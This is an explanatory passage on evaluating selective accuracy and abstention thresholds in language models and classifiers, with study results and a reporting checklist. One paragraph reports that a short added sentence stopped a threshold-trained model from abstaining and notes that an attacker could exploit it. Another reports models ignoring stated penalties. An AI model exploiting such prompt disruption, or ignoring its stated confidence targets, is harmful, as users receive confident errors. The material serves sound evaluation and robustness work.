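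The wording of the instruction matters for larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B, given an instruction that worked for GPT-4o, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one with the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%. Choosing a prompt on the test questions can overstate a model's performance, just as choosing a threshold on them can.

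Training can help, although early attempts failed. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a random t in each question and the matching penalty, but its refusal rate barely depended on t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a common step in training. The model answers each question several times, and the training method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, with no refusals, a larger penalty increases the gap between their rewards and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so the division cancels the penalty's effect.

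He and colleagues removed the division and scaled the rewards to keep very large penalties from dominating. Averaged over eight benchmarks, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% as the target rose from 10% to 90%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Raising the target therefore changed the model's behavior, but at the 90% target its accuracy was still about nine points too low.

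The alternative is to get a confidence score from the model and apply the threshold outside it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives a reason to try this, since it found that as the stated penalties rose, models kept answering hard questions at a net loss but their stated confidence remained stable. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert its response into a probability, and accepted the answer if that probability was above t. The table gives averages for the 12 small models.

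| Threshold t | "I abstain" line: coverage | "I abstain" line: accuracy | Outside threshold: coverage | Outside threshold: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

With the outside threshold, coverage necessarily falls as t rises, but accuracy still depends on the labelled questions. Moon fitted the probabilities on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. At t = 0.75, the outside threshold scored worse on PopQA than always abstaining.

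A threshold in the prompt is also easy to disturb. Moon trained one of the models to follow stated thresholds, and at t = 0.75 the model answered 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question raised that share to at least 93%. An attacker who could add text to the prompt could use this sentence to stop the model from abstaining, though nobody had designed it as an attack.

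### What to report

A claim about accuracy at a threshold should include the following:

- The target and its direction, such as "selective accuracy of at least 99%". It should say whether the target applies to all accepted inputs together, to each class or to each answer.
- The data used to set the threshold, and whether anyone changed the threshold after seeing the test results. For a threshold in a prompt, the claim should give the exact wording and results for several values of t.
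- What coverage is a share of: clean inputs, attacked inputs, or only those for which the model gave a valid answer.
- The threat model and what the attack was trying to achieve, such as a changed label, a confident error or an abstention.
- How the evaluator counts abstentions and handles tied scores. For language models, this includes how the evaluator recognises an abstention. Two ways of doing so gave abstention rates of 20% and 1% for the same model in Moon's tests.
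- The number of accepted inputs, the number of errors and a confidence interval, with a correction if the evaluator tried several thresholds on the same data.

Take the claim "Our classifier has 99% accuracy at 80% coverage under attack." It could describe a classifier that accepts 80% of clean images and almost no attacked ones. It could also describe one whose developers chose the threshold after seeing which attacked images it got wrong. Here is a precise version, with invented numbers:

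> The target was a selective accuracy of at least 99% over all accepted images together. We set the confidence threshold on 5,000 clean photographs and did not change it afterwards. At this threshold, the classifier accepted 900 of 1,000 other clean photographs from the same source. We then ran five attacks on each of these 1,000 photographs. The attacks had full access to the model and the threshold, and changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. For each photograph, we kept the altered version with the highest score for a wrong class. The classifier accepted 800 of these versions and mislabelled three of them, a selective accuracy of 99.6%. We did not count the 200 abstentions as errors. The classifier accepts or rejects images with tied confidence scores together. With 95% confidence, its selective error is at most 0.97% for the same attacks on new photographs from this source.
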